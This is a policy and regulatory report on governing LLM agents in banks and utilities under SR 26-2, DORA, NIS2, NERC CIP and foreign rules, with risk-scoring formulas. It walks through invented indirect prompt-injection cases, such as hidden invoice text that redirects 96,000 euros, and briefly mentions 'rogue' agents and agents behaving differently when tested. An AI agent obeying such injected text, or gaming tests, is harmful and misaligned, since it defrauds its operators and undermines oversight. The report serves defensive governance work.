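# Applying bank and infrastructure regulation to autonomous language model agents

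## Agents with production access, prompt injection and the rules that apply

An agent is a language model that plans steps and uses software tools to carry them out. Banks and utilities are giving agents permission to work in live systems, where an agent might look up a customer's record, change a supplier's bank details or schedule work on a transformer. The rules for these firms were designed for other technology. US bank supervisors wrote their guidance for statistical models, the European Union wrote its laws for IT systems, and the body that sets North American grid standards wrote them for the computers that run power equipment. People disagree about how well these rules fit agents. The hardest case is prompt injection, an attack that uses text the agent reads to control what it does.

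### How an agent works

The model inside an agent produces only text, and the software around it turns some of that text into actions. The software first sends the model the operator's instructions, the task, and a list of the tools it may use, each with a short description. The model returns either an answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to fetch an invoice. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the earlier text and sends all of it back to the model, which selects the next step. This loop repeats until the model returns a message that the task is complete or the software reaches a limit on time or cost.

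Some official definitions are wider. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, wrote joint guidance on AI in operational technology, meaning computers that monitor or control physical equipment. They define AI agents as software that uses AI models to process data, make decisions and start actions on its own. This definition includes programs that have no language model and are therefore immune to prompt injection.

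A credit scorecard makes a good contrast. It takes a fixed set of inputs, such as income and missed payments, applies a fixed formula and returns a number for somebody to use. A bank can have it validated, which means that someone independent checks that it is sound and fit for its use, and the scorecard will be the same scorecard the next day. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, list four ways in which agents differ from models of this kind:

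- An agent can take a different path each time it gets the same request, because the language model makes partly random choices at every step of its reasoning.
- It picks its tools while it works, so nobody can write down its sequence of actions beforehand.
- It may pass part of the job to another agent, and then depends on a system that its owner did not set up and may not know about.
- The supplier of the language model can change it on the supplier's own schedule, so a bank may validate an agent on Monday and be running a different model on Tuesday.

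All four follow from how agents are built. They don't show how often an agent goes wrong, but they explain why a one-off check is less useful for an agent than for a scorecard.

Production access is permission to read or change live systems, rather than test copies. These include systems that handle payments, customer records or plant equipment. An agent gets this access the way any program does, through an account with permissions. When the agent requests a payment, the payment system checks that the account is allowed to make one, but it does not ordinarily check what led the agent to make the request.

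An agent that can only read data carries different risks from one that can also make changes. A read-only agent may leak what it has read or mislead the person relying on it. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER and Sandia National Lab are Using AI* (2026) describes a tool of this kind, in which language models help grid security staff find out when and where an attack is happening. The department says the tool detects and locates threats with 95% accuracy, and mentions no role for it in operating the grid.

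An agent that can make changes may cause a loss before anyone has checked them. Narayanan and Nagaraj propose scoring an agent's impact from 1 to 10. An agent that only retrieves information scores 1. An agent whose recommendations go to a human decision-maker scores 5, and one that can write directly to a trading system or credit engine without human confirmation scores 10. The same language model could receive any of these scores, because the score depends largely on what the firm lets the agent do.

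### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments. The operator's instructions usually come first, then the task, then whatever the tools have returned, such as an invoice, an email or a web page. Developers put special markers between the parts and train the model to give the operator's instructions priority. But the markers are themselves only tokens, and the model has learned the priority from examples. It applies that priority most of the time, but nobody can list in advance the wordings that will make it fail to do so.

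Prompt injection looks similar to SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field meant for, say, a surname, and the database runs it. Programmers can dependably prevent SQL injection by sending the program's own command separately from the surname, so that the database never treats the surname as something to run. Language models have no equivalent, because a model has to interpret an invoice to use it, and the invoice's contents ought to affect what the agent does. "Please pay by the 30th" is a legitimate line in an invoice, and "our bank details have changed" sometimes is too. A filter that stopped all such text from influencing the agent would also stop the agent from doing its job. Training and filtering lower the share of attacks that succeed, though not dependably to zero.

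A prompt injection is text, placed in material a model reads, that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. CISA and ASD's ACSC list prompt injection among the security risks particular to AI, which are additional to the ordinary risks that access control, auditing and encryption address. An injected action is one that an agent takes with its own valid permissions because of a prompt injection.

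Prompt injection can be direct or indirect. In a direct injection, the attacker writes to the agent, for example by telling a bank's customer chat agent to disregard its instructions and show another customer's balance. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants the text in something the agent will read during its normal work. Indirect injection is the greater worry for back-office and maintenance work. A bank knows that strangers use its chat window and can limit what the agent behind it may do. Invoices, emails and equipment bulletins also come from outsiders, but an agent whose job is to process them needs real permissions to do so.

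Jailbreaking is one of three other problems that are easy to confuse with injection. In jailbreaking, a user talks a model into doing something its developer has forbidden, such as giving instructions for a weapon. The wording can look just like a direct injection, and the two overlap when a hostile user tries to override the operator. In an indirect injection, though, the user is usually a victim too, such as an accounts clerk who wanted the agent to pay an invoice correctly.

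An agent can also misbehave without an attacker, by misreading its task or by reaching its goal through means that nobody approved. Anand, Seers and Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, mention "rogue" agents developed by OpenAI that were involved in a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Attackers can also use agents of their own. In the same Reuters story, the security company CrowdStrike said that a person in China had probably used a Chinese-developed agent, together with Anthropic's Claude Code, to hack South Korean banks. That attack came from outside the banks, whereas prompt injection works through an agent that the bank installed and an account that the bank opened for it.

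### Two invented examples

Both of the following cases are invented.

A payments agent in a bank's accounts department reads invoices and emails, and may change payee details and release payments of up to 10,000 euros each. One morning an invoice arrives as a PDF with a paragraph in white text on a white background. A person who opens the file sees an ordinary invoice, but the software that extracts the text for the agent includes the hidden paragraph, which says that the supplier has moved to a new bank and that several overdue sums must be paid that day. The agent changes the supplier's account number to one that an attacker controls. Over the next three hours it sends 12 payments of 8,000 euros, 96,000 euros in all.

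This sequence doesn't look like a break-in, because the attacker stole no password and installed no malicious software. The agent had permission to change payee details, and each payment was 2,000 euros below its limit, which applies to single payments and not to their total. Narayanan and Nagaraj propose a five-step scale of autonomy, from a person approving every action at step 1 to nobody reviewing individual actions at step 5. An agent like this one is at about step 4. It sends unusual cases to staff but processes routine ones without review, and the attack worked because each of the 12 payments passed as routine.

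The maintenance agent at an electric utility reads vendor bulletins and work orders, and it can open a session on an engineering workstation, the computer engineers use to configure the devices that control plant equipment. In its ordinary work, it might match a bulletin about a faulty software version against the equipment the utility owns and prepare the update. An attacker who can tamper with a bulletin, or send a convincing fake, could lead the agent to open a session that no work order called for. The harm is harder to quantify than a loss of 96,000 euros. It depends on what the session permits and what equipment can be reached from the workstation, and it could include physical damage or a loss of supply.

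This second agent is also further from common practice. CISA and ASD's ACSC use the Purdue model, a standard way of dividing industrial networks into levels, from sensors and actuators at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. They place language models typically at levels 4 and 5, perhaps working on data exported from the plant. Levels 0 to 3 typically use older kinds of AI, such as models that predict when a part will fail. The maintenance agent takes in documents at the business levels and also has access to the machinery.

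### How far banks and utilities have gone

The most detailed recent figures for finance come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth in a series of surveys by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates the conduct of financial firms. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 of them completed the full survey, which included detailed questions on agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to do so within a year.

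Most of these agents give advice. All of the 80% use agents to support decisions, while 46% of firms have agents that act within predefined rules and 22% have agents that need human approval for certain actions. Only 2% have agents that start and complete actions with little human involvement at the time. At most 9% of firms, or about nine, use agents for the most sensitive jobs, including executing trades and initiating payments, or plan to in the coming year. Few British firms therefore run anything like the payments agent today, although the sample mixes banks with insurers and investment firms, and the share among banks alone may differ. Of the firms surveyed, 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring of their systems.

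Supervisors expect the numbers to rise. The FCA's *The Mills Review* describes firms as moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, thinks the risks may grow quickly and has asked for further work on agents in payments and financial markets. Anand and colleagues report that three top US regulators, among them the Federal Reserve, have been questioning banks about advanced AI, including whether the banks can control increasingly autonomous systems.

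The evidence for utilities is weaker. Deloitte, which sells advice on the subject, surveyed one executive at each of 60 US investor-owned electric utilities in April 2026. It found that 38% of the utilities were piloting or deploying agentic AI, defined as systems that plan and carry out tasks with minimal human direction. All 60 were piloting or deploying older kinds of machine learning. In a survey by S&P Global, 27% of energy and utilities companies called agentic AI "fully integrated" across the organisation, but that sample includes oil and gas companies. The two figures measure different things in different populations, and neither measures how many agents can reach control equipment, which is what matters for the maintenance agent.

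An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) thinks most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why. That is one person's judgement, but a utility in that position would struggle to tell an injected action from a mistake. Better information may come from New York, where the Public Service Commission took up a requirement in September 2026 that utilities report on their AI operations twice a year (The News International, *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use*, 2026). *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) lists facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service as uses, none of which closely involves the control systems.

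### Three families of rules

Three families of rules matter most for the two examples. The European family consists of two separate laws, so it takes up two rows.

| Rules | Who is bound | Legal status | What they regulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model risk guidance: SR 26-2, which replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026 | Nobody in the strict sense; supervisors address it to US banks | Guidance | Models |
| DORA, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (Regulation 2022/2554) | Financial firms in the EU, since January 2025 | Law, directly binding | ICT (information and communication technology) systems |
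| NIS2 (EU Directive 2022/2555) | "Essential" and "important" entities in the EU, energy companies among them | Law, by way of each country's legislation | Network and information systems |
| NERC CIP, the Critical Infrastructure Protection standards | Owners and operators of the North American bulk power grid | Mandatory standards | Control systems and other computers that the grid depends on |

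The last column presents the most difficulty. Model risk guidance tells banks how to build, validate and govern quantitative models, so it applies to the payments agent only if the agent counts as a model. Narayanan and Nagaraj give the traditional meaning of "model" as a method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. The payments agent contains a model, but its output is a changed account number and 12 transfers.

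DORA and NIS2 avoid that difficulty, because an agent is software running on a firm's systems, whatever else it may be. Their duties on security, testing and incident reporting are easy to apply when a server fails or an intruder gets in, but harder to apply when every system worked as designed and the agent followed instructions in a hidden paragraph. How far the NERC standards apply depends largely on location. They may well cover the engineering workstation, but the agent that opens the session may run on a business network or at a supplier, where they have less reach.

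Which rules apply also depends on where the firm is. A bank running the payments agent is subject to DORA in Frankfurt but looks to the US guidance in Ohio. A utility running the maintenance agent falls under NIS2 in Spain and the NERC standards in Texas. The British firms in the survey are subject to British rules, so the best evidence on adoption comes from outside all three families of rules.

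Specialists draw different conclusions from this. Some would leave agents out of model risk guidance, and some would extend it to them. Others hold that DORA and NIS2 already cover agents, that agents should stay away from grid and plant controls, or that agents need their own rules. Much of the disagreement depends on five practical questions: whether access rules can stop an attack that uses the agent's own permissions, whether testing can show that an agent resists injection, whether a firm must report an injected action as an incident, whether supplier rules cover the model and the content it reads, and whether human approval and stop controls limit the damage.

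## The case for leaving agents out of model risk guidance

In April 2026 the three US federal bank agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on models, and a footnote in the new text excludes generative and agentic AI. The agencies are the Federal Reserve; the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks; and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks. They explain the exclusion in only a few words. Comparing the checks in the guidance with the way an agent works gives a stronger reason for it.

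### What the 2011 guidance asked for

The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued SR 11-7 in April 2011, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017. It is no longer in force, but people still use its terms when they argue about agents. American Banker's opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* traces it to the 2008 financial crisis. Banks had relied on models that underestimated how far losses would move together in a crash, and too few independent people had questioned the results. Sullivan & Cromwell's law firm memo *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) attributes SR 11-7 to banks' growing use of models, which was partly due to new rules on how much capital they had to hold.

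SR 11-7 defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories, techniques and assumptions to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The inputs could rest partly or wholly on expert judgement, but the output had to be quantitative. A credit scorecard fits this definition easily.

Before relying on a model, a bank was supposed to validate it. The OCC's *Bulletin 2011-12* (2011), which carried the same guidance to national banks, names three parts of validation, and SR 26-2 keeps all of them:

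- **Conceptual soundness** concerns the design. A validator would ask why a scorecard counts missed payments, and whether the borrowers in its original data resemble the people applying now.
- **Outcomes analysis** compares the model's output with what happened. If the scorecard gave a group of borrowers a 5% chance of default, about 5% of them should have defaulted.
- **Ongoing monitoring** checks whether the model still works as products, customers and markets change.

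A principle called "effective challenge" ran through all of this. The Federal Reserve's 2011 cover letter described it as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get them fixed. It depended on incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus depends on the model's launch has the wrong incentives, and one whom the trading desk can ignore has no influence. As an example of what can go wrong, Joerg Osterrieder's course slides (*Model Risk Governance*) give the "London Whale" losses at JPMorgan Chase, where traders changed a risk model so that it reported less risk.

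Banks also kept an inventory, a central list of their models. A bank can't validate a model it doesn't know it runs. Osterrieder groups the inventory with other routine record-keeping, such as ranking models by risk, controlling changes to them and leaving an audit trail.

### What changed in April 2026

The agencies issued the new guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve calls it SR 26-2 and the OCC calls it Bulletin 2026-13. The table compares the new guidance with its predecessor and draws mostly on Sullivan & Cromwell's memo.

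| | SR 11-7 (withdrawn) | SR 26-2 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | A quantitative method that turns data into quantitative estimates | Only a "complex" method of this kind; simple arithmetic and most fixed-rule software fall outside |
| Size of bank | No threshold, though the FDIC later set one of $1 billion | "Most relevant" above $30 billion in assets |
| How often to review a model | At least once a year | No set interval |
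| Independence of validators | Detailed advice, including on their pay | Enough independence to stay objective |
| Board of directors | Approves the bank's policies and reviews them yearly | No specific duties; roles should be clear |
| Models from suppliers | Evidence from the supplier, independent validation, contingency plans | Validation and monitoring; no explicit call for contingency plans |
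| Failure to follow the guidance | Formally non-binding, but tied to "supervisory expectations" | No supervisory criticism for this alone |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

According to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the guidance may also be relevant to a bank below the 30-billion-dollar threshold if it uses many complex models or does unusual business.

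Supervisory criticism is how examiners formally tell a bank to fix a problem. Under SR 26-2, examiners will not criticize a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but this assurance also has a limit. A footnote leaves open the possibility of action over violations of law, or over "unsafe or unsound practices" that stem from poor management of model risk.

Another footnote, attached to the definition of a model, excludes generative and agentic AI models. It describes them as "novel and rapidly evolving" and therefore "not within the scope of this guidance". According to the next sentence, each bank's own risk management and governance practices should determine the controls for any tool the guidance doesn't cover. Other kinds of AI stay in scope. If the payments agent consults a conventional fraud score before it releases money, the bank should still validate the score, but the guidance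 doesn't cover the agent that acts on it.

The footnote defines neither "generative" nor "agentic", which leaves some awkward cases. For example, a bank might use a language model to read applicants' payslips and pass the figures to an ordinary scorecard. The scorecard is in scope and the language model presumably is not, although a misread payslip would make the score wrong just as a badly chosen formula would.

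The footnote's effect on the payments agent is also debatable. The agent does not produce quantitative estimates, so a bank could have argued under either definition that it was not a model, and the footnote settled the question. American Banker's opinion piece, which is otherwise critical of the agencies, accepts that applying SR 11-7 rigidly to language models had created uncertainty and slowed careful deployment. The American Bankers Association, the industry's lobby group, welcomed the change as making room for responsible innovation.

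### Why agents fit validation badly

The novelty of agents is a reason to wait, but a weaker one each year. A better argument for excluding them is that validation is the wrong tool for agents, however familiar they become. Validation assumes a stable relation between inputs and outputs that somebody can study. An agent has no such relation, because its steps vary with its tools, the text it has just retrieved and its supplier's updates. Suppose a large bank in Ohio had tried to validate the payments agent before the attack, using the three parts of validation as the Federal Reserve now describes them.

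To assess conceptual soundness, the bank would review and document the model's design, including its assumptions and the choice of data. But the bank did not design the language model and probably knows little about its training data. There is also no theory to examine. Borrowers' behaviour can explain why a scorecard penalises missed payments, but nobody can give a comparable explanation of why a language model took one paragraph of an invoice as an instruction.

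SR 26-2 allows substitutes, such as benchmarking against other models, where theory is of little use. Benchmarking helps less than usual with prompt injection, because a second language model has the same basic weakness and might follow the same hidden instructions.

The validator could still usefully examine the agent's instructions, tools, permissions and payment limit, which the bank itself built. A competent reviewer might well notice that a single agent reads documents from strangers, changes payee details and releases money, and might ask the bank to separate those jobs. However, that is a review of access and process, which banks also carry out for software that contains no model.

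Outcomes analysis fails in a different way. Suppose the bank checks a year of the agent's work and finds mistakes in 40 of 40,000 invoices, an error rate of 0.1%. For a scorecard, last year's error rate is a fair forecast of next year's as long as the applicants are similar. But attackers do not send a random sample of invoices. They can try different wordings until one works and then reuse it, so the agent's error rate on ordinary invoices is almost useless for predicting its error rate on hostile ones.

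The results also arrive too late. A lender can wait months to learn who has defaulted, because each loan is a small part of a large portfolio. The bank in the example would probably discover the fraud when the real supplier complained about not being paid, and by then the 96,000 euros would have been gone for some time.

Ongoing monitoring has to account for changes the supplier makes, because results from before an update apply to a different system. Many suppliers let customers stay on a fixed version for a while, but this only eases the problem, because they eventually retire old versions.

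Even with a fixed model, the usual monitoring reports would probably not have revealed the attack, because twelve payments, all below the limit, would barely have moved a monthly average. An alert that fires when a payee's account number changes and several payments follow on the same day would have been much more likely to detect it. This alert is an ordinary fraud control on the payment system, and it works equally well whether a clerk, an agent or a thief changed the number.

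On this view, a bank that validated the payments agent would spend much effort and learn little about the most important danger. Validation might even do harm if managers took a signed report as proof that the agent needed no supervision.

This argument is good for two of the three parts of validation and fair for the third, conceptual soundness, but it doesn't justify everything the footnote removed. Some systems still in scope are also opaque and change on a supplier's schedule, such as a neural-network fraud detector bought from a vendor. SR 26-2 acknowledges that vendors may withhold their code and data, but still applies its principles to their products. Opacity and outside updates therefore can't be enough to exclude a system from the guidance. The better grounds for excluding agents are that they act instead of estimating, and that a stranger's text can redirect them.

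The inventory and effective challenge also don't depend on a fixed function. A bank can list its agents, name a person responsible for each one, and have someone independent look for flaws, even if it can't predict what an agent will do with a given invoice.

### The objection that nothing replaced the old guidance

American Banker's opinion piece supports removing a framework that did not fit, but its main objection is that the agencies put nothing in its place. Under SR 11-7, each model had a named owner, an independent validator, performance thresholds and required monitoring. No federal model guidance now calls for any of these when a bank installs a payments agent.

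The piece says agents need such arrangements more than scorecards do, because one agent's output often becomes another's input and a mistake can spread through the chain. It also says banks probably won't fill the gap themselves. Most already have an AI committee, a list of approved tools and a policy against using others, but the piece argues that these can create a false impression that somebody has dealt with the risk. It cites a Deloitte survey in which only 21% of companies had a mature way of governing agents. That figure covers companies in general, and banks may do better because they have had model risk teams for years. But the British survey described earlier found a similar gap in finance between having policies and monitoring the systems.

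The federal banking agencies spent the year placing agentic AI outside their guidance, and state attorneys general have objected to Congress and want it to do the opposite (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). Some foreign supervisors already apply their own model risk rules to AI.

SR 26-2 itself contains most of the agencies' reply. The sentence after the exclusion makes each bank responsible for governing the tools that the guidance omits. Sullivan & Cromwell read this to mean that agents remain subject to supervision, under the same general risk management expectations as everything else a bank does. A second opinion piece, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, defends the agencies along similar lines. It suggests that they left agents out because the technology changes too quickly for any fixed framework,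 and calls the footnote "not a reprieve".

In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, likewise argues that examiners have tools they can use now, even though the recent federal guidance did not set rules.

The reply establishes that the Ohio bank has duties, but not what those duties require. An examiner arriving after the loss of 96,000 euros can ask how the bank tested the agent and who challenged its design. The bank will have had to guess beforehand what would count as a good answer, and another bank with the same agent may have guessed differently.

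Bringing agents into SR 26-2 would have changed less than its critics sometimes imply. The guidance is unenforceable for every kind of model, so a bank would have faced no criticism merely for ignoring it when using an agent. Excluding agents removed a shared benchmark, but much of the guidance's weakening came from the rest of the April revision, which also applies to scorecards.

### What examiners now use

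Since September, two sets of supervisors have given their examiners something more specific. The state supervisors' umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, moved first, releasing an "AI Supervisory Framework" on 16 September 2026. According to the group's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, the framework helps state examiners assess AI at state-chartered banks and other state-licensed financial firms.

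*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) describes a playbook that sets out questions examiners may ask, documents they may request and tiers of risk. *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the playbook also covers generative systems that remain outside the federal guidance. States supervise about 79% of US banks by number, but the OCC supervises the largest, including JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America, which have national charters.

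The OCC followed on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a guide for its own examiners. The title is misleading because it follows an executive order that renamed artificial intelligence, so "super intelligence" covers everything that used to be called AI, including quite simple systems. The OCC presents the guide as a supplement to the April guidance. Because the model risk principles apply only to non-generative and non-agentic systems, the guide is "more applicable" to generative and agentic ones. Examiners should assess how AI adds to risks that banks already manage, such as credit losses and operational failures, rather than treat it as a separate category of risk.

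The guide has sixteen components, grouped into six pillars. The right-hand column below applies each pillar to the payments agent and is only an illustration.

| Pillar | What it covers | For the payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The actions the system may take | Whether changing payee details should be part of its job |
| Risk | The consequences if an output or action is wrong | How much money could leave, and whether the bank could get it back |
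| Control | Ways to prevent unauthorised or unsafe actions | A limit on total payments as well as on single ones |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable for it | The name of a responsible manager |
| Resilience | Detecting, containing and recovering from failures | How quickly staff could suspend the agent and trace the 12 payments |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls keep working | Test results, logs and audits |

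The components are the more detailed topics under these headings, such as privacy, testing, cybersecurity and supplier risk. Human oversight appears under both the control and oversight headings, and a later section deals with it.

The OCC's most useful idea is that a bank may classify each use of AI by its potential consequences, by how far people oversee it, and by "transfer of agency", meaning how much of the decision the bank has handed over, rather than by technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. Narayanan and Nagaraj's impact score is based on the same idea. The payments agent would rank high because it can move money without approval and a completed transfer is hard to reverse.

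This approach also avoids some of the trouble with validation, because a bank can judge the consequences of a wrong payment without knowing how likely the agent is to make one. The law firm summary in Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes several components that bear on the problems in the Ohio example:

- Before deployment and after any material change, a bank may write down what an agent is for, what it is not for, which systems it can use and when a person should review or suspend it.
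- Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm, as well as average performance.
- A bank may treat the breadth of an agent's permissions and tools as part of its "attack surface", meaning the places where an attacker could get in.

The OCC also brings back part of what the April footnote excluded. Morrison Foerster reports that certain model risk principles, including those on validation and ongoing monitoring, "may be instructive" for these systems. A bank may adapt how often, how widely and how independently it applies them to allow for systems that behave unpredictably or that a supplier keeps updating. Within seven months of the exclusion, one of the three agencies was suggesting a looser version of the same methods. The OCC seems to have thought that the principles fit agents poorly as written but could still be useful.

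The framework is optional for banks. Morrison Foerster stress that it establishes no supervisory expectations for them and no enforceable standards, and its language is full of "may" and "could". But banks can see from it which questions their examiners are likely to have in front of them, and most will presumably prepare answers. The OCC calls the guide a "living document" and plans to update it regularly.

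The guidance available to the payments agent's owner therefore depends on the bank's charter. A national bank can read the OCC's guide. A state-chartered bank can use the state playbook, but it also has a federal supervisor, either the Federal Reserve or the FDIC, and neither signed the OCC's guide.

A common federal position would have to come from all three agencies, and there are some signs of work towards one. In July remarks reprinted in the community banking newsletter Regulatory Dispatch (2026), Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, discussed a draft report on sound practices for AI from the Financial Stability Board, an international body that watches for risks to the financial system. She invited comments and said the board aimed to finish the report by the end of the year.

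The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the new guidance in April, also announced the agencies' plan to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future." Such a request only collects comments, and any guidance based on them would take longer. In November the OCC still described the April principles as applying to non-generative and non-agentic systems.

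## The case for extending model risk guidance to agents

Two Federal Reserve System economists, writing in a personal capacity, disagree with the reasoning behind the April footnote. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue that agents are models whose outputs drive important decisions, so model risk management is the right framework for them, at least within a single firm. They accept that an agent acts instead of estimating, and that its worst failures come from attackers. They think this changes what a bank should measure, but that the bank should still list its agents, rank them, challenge them and monitor them.

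### Reviewing the whole system

The bank can review little if the entry in its model inventory covers only the language model, but much more if the entry covers the whole payments agent, including its instructions, tools, permissions and payment limit.

Nagaraj and Lee judge how well each part of model risk management carries over to a system of this kind:

- The inventory becomes a register of agents, ranked by how independently they act, how far the bank can reverse their actions and how much they can reach.
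- The usual split between the team that builds a model, an independent risk team and the auditors carries over unchanged.
- Effective challenge becomes red-teaming, in which testers attack the system. It carries over only in part, because real attackers adapt to the defences.
- Monitoring also carries over in part. Attacks change over time, and a model that detects a test may behave differently during it.
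- Capital doesn't carry over. A bank can hold money against bad loans, but no reserve will undo a leak of customer records.

Narayanan and Nagaraj address supplier updates with a register that records the exact version of the language model and a digital fingerprint of the agent's instructions. If either changes, the agent stops until the bank has reviewed it again. Agents in the two highest tiers get no exemptions after a change of model version. This would halt the payments agent whenever the supplier released an update, so the bank would need staff who could still process invoices by hand.

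This is largely ordinary software change control. But the danger lies in the combination of the payments agent's jobs, so separate reviews of the software, the permissions and the payment process could each miss it. Treating the agent as one model makes a single independent reviewer responsible for the combination.

### Britain, Canada and Singapore

Three authorities outside the United States apply rules of this kind to AI. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority does so through supervisory statement SS1/23, and Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions does so through Guideline E-23. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) has written separate guidelines on AI risk.

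| | SS1/23 (UK) | Guideline E-23 (Canada) | AI risk guidelines (Singapore) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 17 May 2024 | Final since September 2025; takes effect 1 May 2027 | Issued 7 October 2026; first phase takes effect 7 October 2027 |
| Firms covered | Banks and similar firms allowed to calculate their capital with their own models | All federally regulated financial institutions, insurers included | All financial institutions |
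| What counts | A quantitative method that turns input data into output, whether or not the output is a number | A method, including machine learning, that processes input data to generate results | All AI technologies |
| Agents | No specific provisions | Autonomy is one factor in a model's risk rating | In scope; MAS will consult on further guidance in 2027 |

A bank would find it harder to argue that the payments agent is not a model under the British or Canadian definition than under the American one, because a changed account number is plainly an "output" or a "result". SS1/23 also asks banks to consider applying the relevant parts of their framework to important decision rules and algorithms that fall outside its definition of a model.

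Singapore avoids the question by regulating AI as such. According to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026), firms must set clear accountability, manage AI risks throughout a system's life and apply the guidelines in proportion to the risk. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) explains that firms also remain accountable for AI that third parties develop or operate. According to Fintech News Singapore, the November 2025 draft expected firms to detect shifts in a system's behaviour, be able to switch it off and decide which changes require revalidation.

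Singapore's general AI risk management guidelines apply to agents, and MAS plans to ask the industry in 2027 what additional guidance would be useful (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*). Firms can already use a toolkit that MAS published in March, which covers agents, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026). MAS has also been developing safeguards for agents with financial firms since the summer (Lim, 2026, *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents*).

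Only the British rules are in force today. Canada's 2017 version of E-23, which covers deposit-taking institutions, applies until next May. Singapore's controls on the life cycle of AI systems, the part of its rules closest to validation, take effect in October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert. So there is little experience to show whether such rules make agents safer.

### Scoring agents and tracing failures between them

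None of the three authorities gives a formula for the risk of an agent, but several papers from 2026 do. Narayanan and Nagaraj start with a score that determines how strictly a bank should treat each agent:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

I is the impact score from 1 to 10 and A is the autonomy score from 1 to 5, both described earlier. T is the sum of the scores for the agent's tools. A tool that only reads internal data adds 0.5, and one that takes irreversible actions, such as wire transfers, adds 5. T cannot exceed 20, so that an agent with 60 harmless tools doesn't rank near the top. Agents that score at least 28.5 are in Tier 1, and those that score from 15.2 up to 28.5 are in Tier 2.

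The paper then deals with agents that depend on one another. It draws them as a graph, with an arrow from each agent to every agent that uses its output. If an agent fails its tests, the framework blocks all the agents downstream. A second formula shows how badly each one is affected:

Rᶜ = R + 15 × F + 5 × B

F is the number of failed agents upstream, and B is the number of upstream agents that the framework has blocked.

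A test of this rule used 17 simulated agents and no language model. When a trade execution agent was made to fail, the framework blocked the six agents that depended on it, while the other ten kept running. One of the six, which sends alerts when a trading limit is breached, had one failed and one blocked agent upstream, so its score rose from 16.4 to 36.4. The test confirms that the code follows the rule, but it cannot show whether a real bank could draw its own graph accurately or how often its agents would fail.

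The framework also monitors how an agent reasons. It converts the agent's written reasoning into vectors (lists of numbers that represent meaning), averages the last 100 runs and compares the result with an average from approved runs:

D = 1 − cos(g, p)

Here g is the approved average, p is the recent one, and D is zero when they point in the same direction. In the simulation, D separated all seven agents whose reasoning had shifted from the ten whose had not, but the vectors were synthetic and the shift was large. The paper also cautions that a model's written reasoning is not always a faithful account of how it reached its answer.

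### Adapting credit-risk formulas

Banks estimate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability of default, the share of the money they would lose and the amount outstanding. Nagaraj and Lee construct a parallel formula for the expected harm from one agent:

EH ≈ PHA × SGH × BR

PHA is the probability of a harmful action. It grows with the number of steps the agent takes before anyone checks its work:

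PHA = 1 − (1 − h)ᵀ

In this formula h is the chance of a harmful action at each step and T is the number of steps. The paper's simulation sets h at 0.4% for financial harm in normal use and 18% under attack. Over 12 steps, the chance of at least one harmful action is therefore about 5% in normal use and 91% under attack.

SGH, the severity of the harm, equals the size of the harm multiplied by (1 − ψ), where ψ is the chance that the bank notices in time multiplied by the chance that it can then repair the damage. If the bank had a 50% chance of noticing the payments agent's transfers in time and a 40% chance of then recovering the money, ψ would be 0.2, and its expected loss would be 80% of the 96,000 euros, or 76,800 euros.

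The blast radius (BR) measures how many accounts, records or systems the agent can reach. An attacker can enlarge it by using permissions the agent holds but rarely needs.

These three quantities are not independent, because a single attack can make harmful actions more likely, harder to detect and wider in reach. Multiplying their averages therefore underestimates the expected loss. In the paper's simulation of 500,000 sessions of a customer service agent, 3% of them under attack, multiplying the averages gave an expected loss of $838 per session, while the true figure was $1,775. Attacks accounted for 98% of the worst 1% of sessions. All the inputs are illustrative, so the dollar amounts are not forecasts, but the same bias would affect any bank that estimated the three quantities separately.

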